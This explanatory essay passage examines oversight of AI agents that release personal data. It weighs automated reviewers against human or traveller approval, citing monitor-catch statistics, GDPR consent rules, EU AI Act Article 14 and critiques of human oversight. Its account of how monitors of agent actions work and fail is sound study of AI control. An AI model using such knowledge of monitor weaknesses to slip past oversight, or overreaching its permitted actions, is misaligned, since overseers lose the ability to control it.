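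That trade-off is worthwhile only if blocking a proper action does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as allowing overreach. This might be true for a taxi to the airport, but is unlikely to be for medical records. The model's judgements might also have been different if it had been told that flagged actions would be blocked. A perfect score on seven actions doesn't show that it would catch every other kind.

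The result also depends on who has the final say. In Anthropic's experiment, letting the testers overrule the reviewer would have cut the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89% to 13%, assuming they made the same decisions after seeing its verdict as they had without it. A warning might have made them more careful, but in Yan's study, people who saw only the actions a model had picked out were no stricter about them than people who saw every action.

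A better arrangement for the insurance request would have software compare it with a written policy and the traveller decide whether to share the data. Either could stop the release. Asking both to judge the actuarial argument would add little, because neither can judge it well.

### Consent and responsibility

Asking the traveller for approval can help catch bad requests, but it can also make a release legitimate. The prescriptions belong to the traveller's private life, so the traveller may share them even for a bad reason or none. An automated reviewer cannot give that permission, however accurate it is.

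The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. For health data, consent must also be explicit, although the law allows some other grounds for using such data. To be informed, people must know at least who will use their data and for what purposes. They don't need to understand the statistics, so the traveller can meet this standard without being able to judge the insurer's argument.

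The regulation instead makes the company responsible for determining what data it needs. Whether or not the traveller consents, the insurer may collect only what is necessary for its purpose, and it must be able to demonstrate this. If it refuses to quote without data it doesn't need, the consent is less likely to count as freely given. The traveller may withdraw consent later, and withdrawing must be as easy as giving it, but withdrawal doesn't make earlier use unlawful or erase what the insurer has already learned.

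An employee can't consent on customers' behalf, so the employee's approval is at most a check that the customers' own consent or another legal ground covers the request. The approval has little value unless the employee is competent to make that check.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses competence more directly. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some uses of remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, so either of them can block the action.

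Under the original Act, these duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones this to as late as December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The list includes pricing life and health insurance, but an agent that only passes on records may fall outside it. The duties fall on companies and public bodies, so they don't require a traveller approving a personal request to be trained.

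Legal duties of this kind can do harm if people can't perform the oversight required. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. Requiring it anyway gives a false sense of security, makes flawed systems look legitimate, and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the human overseer. A data gate could easily have the same effects, since a company whose staff catch one bad request in seven can still tell its customers that a human authorised every release.

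Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to submit both to public review. He doesn't conclude that governments should remove people and let the algorithms run. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, are more hopeful and set out conditions under which a person can oversee a system well. The overseer needs enough power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable intentions. An ordinary approver has the power to refuse, but the traveller lacks access to the facts when the insurer cites its own claims records.

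Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that institutions can plan for unreliable overseers, for example by having them decide collectively and holding them to account. Planted test requests and audits would apply that idea to a data gate.

Green's objection is most serious where an employee approves the release of other people's data, because the approval is then worth little unless it catches errors. It is weaker where the data's owner decides, because a refusal protects the owner's own preference, which no expert could know better. But it still applies if the insurer treats the traveller's consent as proof that the insurer needed the data. It also applies to automated reviewers, since "our AI checked every request" could reassure customers just as misleadingly as "a person approved it". A company should have to publish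 measured error rates before making either claim.
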